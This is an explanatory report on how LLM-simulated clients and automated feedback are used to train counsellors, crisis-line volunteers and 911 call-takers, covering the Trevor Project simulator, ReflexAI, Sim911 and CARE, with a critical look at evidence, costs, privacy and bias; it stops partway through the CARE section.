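# Using AI to train human helpers instead of replacing them in sensitive work

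## How AI is used to train people who help others

Counsellors, doctors, emergency call-takers and police negotiators learn partly by rehearsing with someone who pretends to need their help. In recent years, some universities, helplines and public services have instructed large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text by predicting what comes next, to play this role. An LLM used this way is called a simulated client, or a simulated patient in medical schools and a simulated caller in emergency services.

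*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical session through an imagined trainee, Aki, who has read about counselling skills and wants to try them. Aki picks a case from a library: a 35-year-old veteran who wants to see his children again and keeps meeting legal barriers. The screen gives little background, so Aki has to ask for the rest. Aki types a greeting, the simulated client complains that everyone seems to be against him, and Aki replies. After the chat, a second model comments on Aki's messages. It lists the open questions as a strength, marks places where Aki passed over the client's feelings, and suggests another wording with a reason for it.

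In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) built a second attempt into the software for a psychotherapy class that practised aloud. The student sees one of their own lines beside the model's alternative, describes the difference, considers how the patient would have taken the alternative, and writes what they would say now. No real client is present.

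### Three uses of AI in sensitive work

*AI Systems in Text-Based Online Counselling* (Steigerwald, Burghardt and colleagues, 2026) compares three uses of AI, including training. The uses differ most in who is exposed to the model's mistakes.

In direct care, the AI speaks to the client, as the well-being chatbots Woebot and Wysa do. If the software misses a sign of suicidal intent or reassures someone who is in danger, the mistake affects the client immediately because no person checks the response first.

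In live assistance, the AI suggests replies to a human helper during a real conversation. HAILEY, for example, suggests more empathic wording to volunteers on the peer-support site TalkLife. The helper can reject a bad suggestion, but this safeguard is weaker when the helper is hurried or has come to rely on the tool. The client may not know that software contributed to the answer.

When AI is used to train helpers, its mistakes reach the trainee first. A simulated client that behaves oddly wastes twenty minutes of the trainee's time. A feedback model, which comments on the trainee's replies, can do more lasting harm, because a trainee who learns a bad habit from it will repeat that habit with every later client. Steigerwald and colleagues also worry that a whole cohort of counsellors could learn one narrow style from one system. Clients are therefore still exposed to the AI's mistakes, but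 indirectly and after a delay, which is valuable because it gives a supervisor time to notice them.

Research on LLMs in mental health has focused mostly on uses other than training helpers. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed this work and found that therapy took the largest share, followed by diagnosis and then education.

### What trainees practised with before

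The cheapest way to rehearse is peer role-play, in which one trainee plays the client and another plays the helper. *Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025) reports that the Dutch children's helpline De Kindertelefoon, which trained more than 340 new volunteers in 2023, has one counsellor play the child.

Medical schools also hire standardised patients, human actors who learn to play a case the same way for every student. The neurologist H. Barrows introduced such actors in the 1960s, according to the review *Enhancing Cross-Cultural Competence of Medical and Healthcare Students*. Psychotherapy courses began using them much later. Many medical papers also call these actors simulated patients, so the term can mean either a person or a program.

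*Using standardized patients to train telephone counselors for a clinical trial* (Rogers, Gillespie and colleagues, 2014) reports the labour cost of practice calls with actors for counsellors who were preparing to help American veterans stop smoking. Writing two cases and preparing two actors cost about $1,475, and each one-hour session cost about $314, in 2009 dollars. Of that $314, about $50 paid the actor, roughly $150 paid a clinical psychologist to listen to the recording, score it and discuss it with the counsellor, and most of the rest covered the counsellor's own time. Rogers and colleagues considered this modest, and it is for a handful of counsellors, but at the same rates, one session for each of De Kindertelefoon's new volunteers would have cost over $100,000.

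*Cost-effectiveness of peer role play and standardized patients in undergraduate communication training* (Bosse, Nickel and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar pattern in working hours. The researchers randomly assigned 69 medical students to practise difficult conversations with the parents of sick children, either with one another or with actors. The training took 112 working hours when students practised with one another and 172 with actors, but tutors worked 86 hours either way. The students who practised with one another scored slightly higher in the final examination, 81.6% against 78.0%. They were also better at understanding the parents' perspective. The researchers suspect that playing the parent helped, which someone who practises only with software doesn't get to do.

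In both sets of figures, the scarce resource is an experienced person's attention. Using an LLM to replace only the actor therefore leaves most of the cost in place, which is a large part of the case for automating comments as well. Scheduling is a separate problem. Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht (2026) point out in *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* that role-play needs a partner and usually a supervisor, so trainees get few chances to practise alone.

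Scripted virtual patients were an earlier solution to the scheduling problem. They date back to PARRY, a 1972 program that imitated a paranoid patient for interviewing practice. Developers had to write the answers in advance, which made each case expensive and typically limited a program to one. The original version of Lilobot, a scripted simulation of a bullied child for helpline training, compared the trainee's message with a list of expected ones and sent back one of four prepared replies. If the message was not on the list, Lilobot sent a stock line such as "I want you to call my school", even when it did not fit the conversation.

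LLMs remove the need for most of the script, but creating a case still costs money. The midwifery study *Telehealth Simulations with Generative Artificial Intelligence in Midwifery Education* reports that programming a new case typically costs $5,000 to $9,000, plus a monthly fee for each learner, with no actor to pay for each session. Creating a case can take much less. For the ten-week psychotherapy class, an LLM drafted 30 simulated patients from the course readings, and a teaching assistant corrected them.

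### The parts of a training system

The **persona** is a written description of the client and how they behave, which the model receives before the conversation starts. VirCo, a German platform for training online counsellors, has a persona called Lina. She quit cannabis a week ago after smoking around seven joints a day, her husband still smokes, and she is afraid she may have to leave him. Specialists wrote seven such personas from sources that included email counselling records and public forum posts.

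An AI client given only facts tends to be too articulate and too easy to help, so designers also add rules for how it should behave. One patient in the psychotherapy class was instructed to keep its replies to three sentences and respond to suggestions with doubt. Its instructions also included "Don't be so self-aware or good at recognizing your own problems."

**Dialogue control.** In the simplest design for a simulated client, the LLM receives the persona and the conversation so far and writes the client's next line, with only its instructions to keep it on course. Many published systems do this with OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. Those models date from 2024, so the evidence on simulated clients lags behind the models now on sale.

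Al Owayyed and colleagues wanted a tighter grip, because De Kindertelefoon teaches a conversation in five phases: build rapport, clarify the child's story, set a goal, work towards it, wrap up. They kept Lilobot's rules and put LLMs around them. A trainee's message now passes through these steps:

1. The software finds the closest matches among more than 2,000 labelled example messages, and an LLM uses them to name the trainee's intent, such as asking about a feeling.
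2. That intent changes the child's stored beliefs, for instance how far the trainee can be trusted.
3. The beliefs determine what the child currently wants, and the rules select a reply with four sample wordings.
4. An LLM writes a fresh reply in the same tone, fitted to what the trainee actually typed.

If no intent matches, an LLM generates a reply based on the persona and the child's current goal. If a trainee skips phases, the child may leave the chat. This control required someone to write the rules and label the examples, even for a single scenario about bullying.

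Typed practice suits typed work such as chat-line counselling, where the counsellor never hears the client. For face-to-face or telephone work, developers add speech. *Toward Accessible Psychotherapy Training Using AI-Driven Interactive Patient Avatars* (2026) describes a system that transcribes what the trainee says. One LLM checks the transcript against the methods of the therapy the trainee is learning, and another writes the patient's answer, which an animated figure speaks.

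A feedback model can comment after each of the trainee's messages or at the end of the conversation. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) describes a thorough version of end-of-conversation feedback. The trainee writes a case summary, up to three possible diagnoses and a statement of risk. An LLM then scores the consultation from 1 to 5 in seven areas, including rapport, history-taking and risk assessment, and must cite evidence from the transcript for its scores. A separate request to the model produces advice, with an example of better phrasing.

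The scores AI gives trainees need checking against human ones. *AI-supported case-based learning in medical education* (Abidi, Almazan and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which GPT-4o gave medical students an average of 82% for their handling of cases, while faculty experts gave them 70%. A constant error like this is easy to subtract once someone has measured it, but a trainee practising alone has no way of knowing about it.

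The software saves a transcript of each conversation, so a teacher can read it later instead of sitting in. VirCo lets students attach notes to each message and request comments from their trainer, fellow students or the AI. Trainers assign some conversations as formal assessments and leave others as free practice. These records could harm a trainee if they reached an employer or licensing body, so Steigerwald and colleagues want them kept confidential.

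### How researchers judge the training

The easiest outcomes to measure are whether trainees liked the practice and whether they feel more able afterwards. These questionnaire measures are also the least informative, because both can be high when skill has barely changed. *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training* (Wang, Duggal and colleagues, 2026) reports a one-year randomised trial of a patient chatbot at a British medical school. Students were generally very satisfied with the chatbot, but their communication scores did not rise significantly more than those of classmates who went without it.

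Performance with a simulated client is better evidence because it is based on what the trainee does. Raters or software usually count microskills, which are small observable helping behaviours such as open questions, expressions of empathy and reflections (giving back to the client what they have conveyed). But the test closely resembles the practice, so a trainee may have learned only what works with that chatbot.

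Testing students with an actor avoids that problem. The usual format is the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students move through timed stations, each with a set task, and a trained examiner scores them against a fixed marking scheme. An OSCE doesn't show transfer, which is whether a skill gained in simulation appears in work with real people, because the actor is not in distress and the student knows that someone is marking. *Digital Standardized Patients*, a proposal for evaluating AI patients, overstates what OSCE results show when it lists them as a measure of transfer to clinical practice. Observing trainees with real clients would give direct evidence of transfer. The strongest evidence would come from what happens to those clients, such as whether they follow their treatment or recover.

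Few studies of digital communication training measure its effects on clinical practice or patients. *Use of Digital Technology for Developing Communication Skills* (Seripenah, Emery and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 studies of such training for doctors and medical students, 15 of which involved AI. Twenty-three measured only learners' reactions, including confidence, and 91 measured knowledge or skill in a teaching setting. Six measured behaviour in clinical practice, and one measured effects on patients. About three quarters of the studies with favourable results either had no comparison or compared the same learners before and after training.

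Researchers often report the size of a gain as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Suppose examiners mark empathy out of 100. Trainees who received feedback average 66, those who did not average 60, and the standard deviation is 12. Then d is 6 divided by 12, or 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee with feedback does better than about 69% of those without. If the scores were spread twice as widely, the same six points would give a d of only 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

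Abidi and colleagues list a study of an AI tool for practising diagnostic conversations in which students' scores rose from 50 to 87. The effect size (d) was 2.58, more than three times the threshold for "large". But the study had no control group, so this figure combines any effect of the AI practice with everything else that changed between the two tests, including the students' experience of taking the first test.

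## Crisis lines: the Trevor Project simulator and its successors

Many crisis lines rely on volunteers without clinical training, whose first mistakes could harm someone who is suicidal. Simulated clients let them practice beforehand. The Trevor Project, an American charity that runs phone, chat and text lines for LGBTQ young people, launched the best-known early system, the Crisis Contact Simulator, in March 2021. Two of the charity's executives later founded ReflexAI, which sells similar practice to other crisis lines, including the one for American veterans.

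### The Crisis Contact Simulator

At the launch, the Trevor Project (2021) had just over 700 volunteers answering chats and texts. It estimated that 1.8 million LGBTQ young people in the United States seriously consider suicide each year. Demand at times nearly doubled during the pandemic, according to Google's *How AI helps volunteers support LGBTQ youth in crisis*. The charity wanted to triple its digital volunteers within the year and eventually increase them tenfold. But each trainee needed several one-to-one role-plays with staff, and nearly 70% of the digital volunteers worked nights and weekends, outside office hours.

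Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave the Trevor Project $2.7 million and lent it nearly 30 employees. The team tried several models and chose GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. GPT-2 did not follow written instructions the way later models do, so a written persona alone would not have kept it in character. The team therefore fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on a smaller set of examples, taken from thousands of transcripts of role-plays between staff and trainees. Staff then chatted with the simulator and rated whether it was sensible, specific and authentic.

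Metz reports in *How chatbots are being used to train crisis counselors* that the personas did not draw on conversations with real young people. This protected people who had written to the line in confidence, but it meant that the model was imitating instructors who were imitating teenagers. Maggi Price, who studies health services for transgender young people at Boston College, told Metz that she found the idea promising but worried about how well such a chatbot could represent a real person.

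The first persona, Riley, is an anxious, depressed teenager in North Carolina who is struggling to come out as genderqueer. The charity built the second persona, Drew, without Google's help and announced it in December 2021. Drew is a 21-year-old transgender man in California whose co-workers harass him and who can't afford to quit. He types in lower case and pauses for varying lengths of time, like someone switching between devices.

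In a demonstration that Metz watched, a counsellor asked Drew how it had felt to talk to his boss, and Drew answered "sorry, idk :/". The model could not always produce a proper answer, which the charity's staff saw as useful because the trainee has to find another way to ask. They have a point, since plenty of real teenagers answer like that. But a teenager who types "idk" may be avoiding the subject, and a trainee can't tell whether they are learning to handle that or a model's failure to follow the conversation.

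When the Trevor Project (2021) introduced Drew, it explained that trainees did their first two role-plays with the simulator, at times that suited them, and then moved on to role-plays with instructors. A trainer still read each simulated conversation and gave feedback, so the simulator saved time for the person who would have played the client but not for the reviewer.

The charity promised in both announcements that young people who contacted it would always reach a trained human, but AI can still affect how soon they do. The work with Google also produced a model that assesses the suicide risk of people who make contact, so that those at highest risk reach a counsellor sooner. If the model underestimates someone's risk, that person may wait longer for help.

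By December 2021, the charity had trained more than 1,000 counsellors with the simulator. Metz put its total number of digital counsellors at 1,205, about 500 more than in March but well short of the roughly 2,100 needed to triple the March figure. Many of the new counsellors had probably replaced volunteers who left, and faster training doesn't stop people leaving. The figures also don't show how many counsellors the charity would have trained without the simulator.

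It is unclear whether the Trevor Project still uses the simulator. In June 2026, its volunteer page described 40 hours of training over eight weeks and did not mention the simulator. Trainees had to book role-plays in advance, between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Eastern time, the kind of restriction the simulator had removed in 2021. This suggests that volunteers no longer train with it, but no announcement of its retirement has turned up. The shortage had also changed, as the charity had a large backlog of applicants, no training groups scheduled for general volunteers, and no date for reopening applications.

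### ReflexAI and the Veterans Crisis Line

Sam Dorison and John Callery founded ReflexAI in 2022, when other crisis organisations began asking for the technology, according to Hepburn's *Flight Simulators for Mental Health*. The company automated the feedback that the Trevor Project had left to trainers. Dorison said in a conversation published by Hopelab that trainees get a feedback card as soon as a simulation ends, covering skills such as risk assessment, empathy and adherence to protocol. ReflexAI also sells software that scores a centre's real conversations.

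Many of its customers belong to the network behind 988, the number that Americans can call or text in a mental health crisis. In *Can AI Train Crisis Counselors?*, an interview from 2025 or later, Dorison told Hepburn that the company works with more than 20 centres, over 10% of the network. It adapts the personas to each centre. At Lines for Life in Oregon, for example, the teenagers who staff a youth line after school practise with simulated young people. In three other simulations, the persona is worried about a friend or relative, so the counsellor has to judge the risk to a person who isn't on the line.

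ReflexAI's biggest public customer is the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the Veterans Crisis Line. The company won second place in Mission Daybreak, a $20 million VA competition for ideas to prevent veteran suicide. The first full group of new crisis line trainees used its simulations in May 2024, according to Mission Daybreak's *ReflexAI*. That September, the Department of Veterans Affairs (2024) described eight personas that trainees messaged during initial training. There were 14 simulations by October 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Inside Mission Daybreak* (2025), and Dorison told Hepburn that trainees go through about 16.

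The simulations were still in use in 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) lists AI-based training for the crisis line among the department's existing tools. A federal contract record on HigherGov shows that an order for ReflexAI's role-play training began on 15 December 2025. Its current period ends on 14 December 2026, and extensions could carry it to 2030 at a total cost of up to $17 million. The order had one bidder, and the department had committed $3.9 million to it by June 2026.

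The $3.9 million would pay for about 12,000 reviewed sessions with an actor at $314 each, the cost in the study of stop-smoking counsellors. That is about ten sessions for each of the crisis line's 1,200 or so responders. The comparison is rough, because the $314 is in 2009 dollars and the order also covers other staff in the department's suicide prevention office, but the software is not obviously cheaper than actors at this scale. Its clearer advantage is that trainees can practise at any hour and repeat a case as often as they like.

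Like the Trevor Project, the department keeps the simulations away from people in crisis. In its 2024 release, the department promised that ReflexAI would never replace the line's responders. Officials have been less definite about AI in general. In September 2025, Representative Nikki Budzinski asked them to commit to not using AI as a substitute for crisis interventions. Evan Carey, who was running the department's AI institute, gave a weaker assurance, saying he knew of no current plans "to use AI as a treatment device instead of providers" (Government Executive, *AI-based suicide prevention efforts at VA always have human involvement, official says*, 2025).

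### What the evidence shows

The most substantial evidence comes from ReflexAI, the seller. Its *Increased Practice Simulations and Feedback Results in Stronger 988 Counselor Performance* (2025) compared 174 counsellors at Volunteers of America Western Washington, a 988 centre. AI models rated 41,993 of their real interactions with people in crisis as high, medium or low on several measures. The table shows how much more often counsellors in each other group received a high rating than the 91 who had completed fewer than four simulations.

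| Simulations completed | Counsellors | Overall | Risk screening | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four to seven | 32 | +5% | +2% | +5% |
| Eight or more | 51 | +17% | +18% | +16% |

The study's one real strength is that it looks at work with actual callers. But it can't show that the simulations caused the difference, because nobody assigned counsellors at random to do more or fewer of them. Keen counsellors may have chosen to do more. Those who had worked there longer also had more time to reach eight, since the count included practice after initial training. The table fits these explanations. If practice alone were responsible, it would be odd for four to seven simulations to improve risk screening by 2% and a few more to raise the gain to 18%.

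The scoring is also a problem, because ReflexAI's software coaches trainees on risk assessment and empathy, and AI models then graded their real calls on the same qualities. Counsellors may have learned to write and speak in ways that such models reward, whether or not callers benefit. ReflexAI gives no human ratings for comparison, and no scores from before the training. It doesn't give the underlying rates either, so even the size of the gap is uncertain. If the least-practised group got the top rating in half of its conversations, "17% more" could mean 67% (an increase of 17 percentage points) or 58.5% (a relative increase of 17%).

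The other evidence is thinner. Mission Daybreak reports that crisis line leaders and trainers gave the tools "high marks on all dimensions" in pilots, but gives no figures. People who used or worked on the Trevor Project's simulator have commented favourably on it. No independent evaluation of either system has turned up.

Research on similar tools doesn't fill the gap. Al Owayyed and colleagues had 37 people recruited online counsel both the scripted and the LLM-assisted versions of their simulated bullied child. Participants found the LLM-assisted version more believable and liked it better, but the researchers didn't test whether anyone became a better counsellor. The randomised trial of CARE, a practice tool for novice counsellors, excluded suicidal clients.

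A crisis line could run a better test by giving simulated practice to a random half of its new volunteers and comparing the two halves on real conversations. It could use a measure like the one Cornell University researchers and Crisis Text Line, another American service, have developed to track how volunteers improve at handling conversations that start to go wrong (*Cornell researchers track how crisis counselors learn from difficult conversations*, 2026).

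### Asking about suicide

Crisis counsellors have to ask people directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves. Beginners find this hard, partly because many people fear that the question will plant the idea. Dorison told Hepburn that the clinical evidence shows asking does not make an attempt more likely. Dan Fichter, who led the Trevor Project's AI work, said that most trainees had probably never typed the question to anyone, real or simulated, before they typed it to Riley or Drew.

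Asking about suicidal thoughts suits simulation unusually well because the question takes only a sentence or two, and a trainee can get it wrong and try again without putting anyone at risk. A simulation can also make asking necessary. Drew, the simulated client, reveals his suicidal thoughts only if asked, so a trainee who avoids the subject will miss the most important fact in the case.

The wording of a question about suicide is also fairly easy to assess. Dorison's example of a good question acknowledges that the person has been struggling, then asks, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" His example of a bad one is "You wouldn't think about trying to kill yourself, right?", which pushes the person to say no.

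According to the request reproduced in FORUM's *VA RFI*, the department also wanted a supplier to provide practice in what counsellors do after asking, including making a plan to reduce the danger, talking about access to lethal means such as guns, and sending emergency help. It asked for simulations of whole calls with several possible endings. A trainee can rehearse what to say at each of these points, but can't rehearse waiting to hear whether help arrived in time.

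Typed practice leaves out more of the job for counsellors who will answer phones. When typing, they can delete a clumsy question before sending it, but a caller will hear them hesitate. They also have to listen for crying, slurred speech or a long silence. ReflexAI now also offers spoken simulations, which should help.

Neither format reproduces the fear of talking to someone who might die. Joel Lam, a Trevor Project employee who trained with Riley, told Metz that the role-play was a little less stressful because he knew no real person was at the other end. That probably makes it easier to ask the question for the first time, but it leaves the trainee less prepared for the pressure of a real conversation. The Trevor Project addresses this later in training, when supervisors closely monitor new counsellors' first conversations with real young people.

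## Emergency call-takers: Sim911 in Nashville

Researchers in Nashville, Tennessee, built a simulated caller from thousands of recorded calls to 911, the American emergency number, whereas the Trevor Project kept young people's real conversations out of its simulator. The system, Sim911, came from a partnership between Vanderbilt University and the city's Department of Emergency Communications. Department staff call it Angie, after a retired colleague with a reputation for knowing everything, according to Vanderbilt University's *SimER*.

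A 911 call-taker has to find out where the emergency is, ask the questions the department's protocol requires, and tell the caller what to do until help arrives. A simulated caller needs accurate facts as well as believable emotions, because a trainee can't practise finding an invented street on the map.

### The old practice calls

Chen, Chason and colleagues (2024) report in *Sim911* that each trainee used to make about 60 practice calls, lasting 3.5 minutes on average. An experienced dispatcher played the caller while an instructor directed the exercise. A class of 12 therefore needed 42 hours of calls and at least 84 hours of experienced people's time, or seven hours per trainee. This is a small part of a new call-taker's full instruction, which Chen and Ma (2026) put at up to 720 hours in *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI*, but it takes up the time of people whom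 a short-staffed centre needs on the phones.

The old training calls also covered a narrow range of incidents and callers. The department's recordings covered more than 200 kinds of incident, while initial training used 40 incident types and 15 call templates. Only four of the 33 training scenarios that the researchers reviewed involved vulnerable callers, such as people with limited English. A training coordinator told Chen and Ma that human role-players can't portray such callers consistently over dozens of calls.

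### From archive to simulated caller

The researchers started with dispatch logs, recordings and transcripts of 11,841 calls from November 2022 to May 2024. They reviewed each call by hand and tagged it. Some tags describe the type of incident, circumstances such as severe weather, and special requests such as a bomb squad. Others describe the caller's age group and emotional state, or identify a vulnerable group with labels such as "unhoused", "mental health" and "non-native speaker". The tagged calls form a searchable archive. A separate store holds real local addresses, a map of how places connect, and the protocols that set out which questions to ask.

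Chen and colleagues illustrate the next stage with a car crash. The tags call for a crash report with a medical emergency in severe weather, from an adult who is homeless and not a native English speaker. Sim911 turns them into a caller as follows:

1. The software chooses a preset version of the LLM to suit the caller's age and emotional state.
2. It searches the archive for past calls with matching tags and gives the LLM access to them, along with the addresses, map and protocols. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, because the model writes with relevant records to hand.
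3. It adds a step-by-step explanation of the scenario and how the call should proceed.
4. It adds things that similar callers said in the past, as examples of how this caller might talk. Together with the tags, these examples serve as the persona.
5. The LLM writes the caller's next line, which then has to pass several checks.

The format check discards replies that would cause software errors. For the alignment check, a small language model identifies the type of incident in the reply, and the software discards the reply if it doesn't match the scenario, such as when the caller starts describing a burglary instead of a crash. For the factual check, another small model picks out the address, and the software discards the reply if no such place exists. As a final check, users can rate a reply, comment on it or reject it.

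If a reply fails an automatic check, the LLM tries again, up to three attempts in total. Raising the limit from one attempt to three increased the share of poor replies filtered out from 53% to 98%, and the delay from 24 to 61 milliseconds per token (a word or part of one). Allowing four or five attempts made little further difference. If the third attempt also fails, Sim911 sends the best reply it has, so the trainee can still get a report of a crash on a street that doesn't exist.

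The address check could also remove useful mistakes by discarding every non-existent address. Real callers misremember street numbers, and helping them work out where they are is part of the job.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers switched off one component at a time and used scripts to ask the simulated caller the kinds of questions call-takers had asked in 2,641 past calls. Google Maps could find 99% of the locations given by the full system, compared with 61% for GPT-4o alone. Removing only retrieval lowered the figure to 61%, while removing only the checks lowered it to 89%. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the model real records rather than from catching its mistakes afterwards.

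The full system's wording was also much closer to that of the original calls, scoring 0.85 against GPT-4o's 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. This result needs more caution because some of the resemblance may be copying. The test calls came from the same department and the same months as the archive, and Chen and colleagues don't mention keeping the two separate.

### Four classes and ten opinions

By the time the researchers wrote their paper, the department had used Sim911 in four training classes and logged 26.55 hours of simulation and 228 completed calls. Four classes of 12, with 60 calls per trainee, would make 2,880 calls, so the simulator supplied about 8% of them. The researchers count those hours as time saved for dispatchers. As at the Trevor Project, this is true only for the person who would have played the caller, because training managers still monitored the simulations.

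In the user study, nine of the ten respondents (90%) rated Sim911 at least as effective as human-led training. The respondents were six training officers, two working call-takers and two trainees who happened to be available. The nine include people who found it "somewhat similar" as well as people who found it more effective, and Chen and colleagues don't give the split. Even if the ten had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with true support of anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

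Their comments were warm. One had talked a simulated pregnant caller through giving birth, and another had handled a call from a simulated child who refused to do anything until his mother arrived. But a trainee who enjoys a realistic call may still forget to confirm the address in the next one. To show that Sim911 improves call handling, researchers would have to compare how quickly and accurately trainees obtain locations, follow protocol and give instructions with and without it.

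In the sample transcripts, the simulated callers also seem easier to handle than real ones. They are orderly and polite. One gives an address that the trainee can't find, supplies another and thanks the trainee for understanding. A real caller in the same appendix, asked for a location, wonders aloud whether to ring a different number, then describes a suspicious car. One simulated caller does make a useful correction, though. When the trainee wrongly mentions a red car, the caller replies that they never gave a colour.

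### The people in the recordings

Real calls include details that a designer might not think to invent, such as that caller's detour. But the callers were seeking help, often on one of the worst days of their lives, and weren't offering their calls as training material.

Chen and colleagues removed personal identifiers, stored the data on secure servers and obtained approval from a research ethics board. They paid the staff who took part and let them leave a session at any time, but they don't mention asking callers for permission.

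The appendix includes a real call made on behalf of a homeless man. Names and places are blanked out, but his age, symptoms and housing situation remain, so someone who was there that day could probably recognise him.

Retrieval adds another risk because it gives the LLM excerpts from real calls. A distinctive detail from a recording could end up in a practice call, where a trainee who knows the neighbourhood might recognise it. None of the automatic checks tests for this. Sim911 also used GPT-4o through OpenAI's online service, so any excerpts in the model's instructions would have left the department's servers.

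Developers can reduce these risks by using fewer calls. *DispatchMAS* (2025) describes a simulated caller that takes its urgency and emotional tone from five real 911 transcripts, and much of its content from a national dispatch curriculum. That exposes far fewer people, but five transcripts can't supply much variety. Alternatively, developers can keep the large archive and search each simulated reply for phrases or combinations of details that match a recording.

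### Simulating an "unhoused" caller

The labels for vulnerable callers address a gap in the old training. Someone without a home may have no address to give, so the call-taker has to work from landmarks. After staff tried early versions, Chen and Ma concluded that variety among callers mattered more than variety among incidents. Trainees practice different skills when a calm native speaker reports a heart attack than when a panicked caller with little English does.

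Annotators inferred the label "mental health" from the conversation, and applied "low-income housing area" based on where the call came from. A neighbourhood's income is a poor guide to how any one resident talks, so an LLM told to portray a caller from a low-income area may fall back on stereotypes.

The researchers' measure of equity could reward exaggerated portrayals. They tested whether a classifier could recognise each label from the simulated caller's words, and treated higher accuracy as better. Accuracy was 74% for unhoused callers, 78% for low-income housing, 84% for non-native speakers and 86% for mental health. But a simulated caller who constantly mentioned sleeping rough would be very easy to recognise as unhoused. The researchers also checked whether each simulated caller resembled real callers with the label more than real callers without it. This ties the portrayal to real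 speech, but it still favours simulated callers who differ from callers without the label.

Examples from real calls should somewhat limit bias in the model's portrayals, and Chen and colleagues say they consulted experts on bias. Dispatch staff and trainees rated the portrayal of unhoused callers 4.1 out of 5, but the researchers report no ratings from people who had been homeless. A trainee who has learned from a bad portrayal to expect confusion from callers with mental illness may be slower to believe one who reports a fire. The crash scenario is a better example of how to use these labels, because the caller happens to be homeless and is calling about something else.

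### Later work by the same group

Like ReflexAI, the Nashville group later automated the trainer's comments. In *LogiDebrief*, Chen, An and colleagues (2025) turned the department's manuals into 2,215 requirements, each with its own conditions. For example, if the caller reports a snake bite, the call-taker should warn against raising the limb. An LLM answers narrow questions about the transcript, and fixed logical rules combine the answers into a review form. On 1,244 real calls that human reviewers had also assessed, LogiDebrief scored 94% for completing whole forms correctly. The same LLM scored 59% when it worked from the manuals and examples without the rules.

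In a blinded comparison, 25 of 27 participants, most of them trainees, preferred LogiDebrief's feedback to that of human reviewers. This is better evidence of what trainees like than the Sim911 survey, because participants didn't know which feedback came from software.

LogiDebrief also reviews call-takers' real calls, so it monitors staff as well as training them. Vanderbilt University misreads the study when it credits the software with raising the share of calls reviewed from 3.32% to 85.05%. Staff usually review 2,000 to 2,300 calls in four weeks. The software reviewed 1,701 in that time, and 85.05% is 1,701 divided by 2,000. Staff had also reviewed 1,244 of those 1,701 calls, and adding the other 457 would raise the share of all calls reviewed to only about 4%.

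In the version that Chen and Ma studied, trainees speak to the simulated caller over the same kind of telephone equipment they will use at work. The system had 190 users and 1,120 sessions in six months. When users reported errors in the automatic assessment, quality assurance staff checked the recordings and found that 28% of the reports reflected the trainee's own mistake. One trainee heard an address, moved on without confirming it, and then complained about getting no credit for verification. Chen and Ma emphasise that people under stress blame the software, but reviewers did not attribute the other 72% of reports to trainee error.

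The group's newest system, *PACE* (Chen, Zhang and Ma, 2026), recommends each trainee's next practice calls. It divides the work into 1,053 skills and estimates the trainee's mastery of each as the share of attempts that succeeded, with some attempts counting more than others. For example, a trainee with six successes and two failures at checking whether a patient is conscious might have an estimate of 75%. If another failure is a slip, it counts as half a failure and lowers the estimate to 71%. If it comes from misunderstanding the protocol, it counts as one and a half and lowers the estimate to 63%. The software also allows for forgetting when a trainee hasn't practised a skill for a while.

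PACE's recommendations matched trainers' decisions in 881 of 923 past cases. The evidence that it speeds up learning is much weaker, because the 40 trainees in that experiment were simulated by another LLM. With PACE, the fast learners among them reached competence in about 20% fewer sessions than with the best rival method. But the researchers defined the simulated trainees by their rates of learning and forgetting, which are the quantities PACE estimates, and real trainees may not fit that description as well.

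Besides using AI for training, the group built Auto311, an AI system that speaks directly to people who call about non-emergency problems and transfers complex cases to staff. Many in the field seem open to this. Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 740 emergency communications professionals named non-emergency calls, transcription and translation among the tasks where AI should start.

None of the group's studies followed trainees from simulation to live calls, and Chen and Ma list live-call quality among the outcomes for future research. Nashville is unusually well placed to study live-call quality because LogiDebrief can assess practice and real calls against the same requirements.

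## Novice counsellors: practice with and without feedback

Trainees on the Veterans Crisis Line get both a simulated client and automatic comments, so an improvement in their work wouldn't show which of the two had helped. A team led from Stanford University tested the effect of feedback separately in a trial of CARE, a practice tool for novice counsellors. The researchers randomly assigned 94 novices to practise with a simulated client, with or without AI feedback. The novices who got feedback improved at some basic skills. Those who only practised did not improve, and they showed less empathy at the end than at the start.

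### How CARE works

GPT-4o plays CARE's clients. Stanford HAI's *Using LLMs To Improve Workplace Social Skills* (2026) describes 25 of them, including a depressed teenager whose family favours a sibling. Experienced counsellors supplied rules for the clients' behaviour so that helping them would not be too easy. They used Roleplay-doh, a method that turns experts' criticisms of a simulated client into instructions. The system checks each reply against the rules and writes a new one if the reply breaks a rule.

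The feedback comes from a much smaller model, Llama-2 13B, which Meta released in 2023. Chaszczewicz, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors*, describe how they trained it to comment as a supervisor would. They first held four one-hour sessions with senior psychotherapy supervisors, each with over 20 years' experience, about how they go through a beginner's transcript. The resulting feedback has up to five parts:

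1. The model judges whether the trainee's reply was appropriate. If it was, the model suggests no changes.
2. If it wasn't, the model states what the counsellor should be trying to achieve at that point and how the reply could serve that goal better.
3. It names the skills that need work, from a list of eight that includes empathy, questions, reflections and suggestions.
4. It offers an alternative reply.
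5. It may also name skills that the trainee used well.

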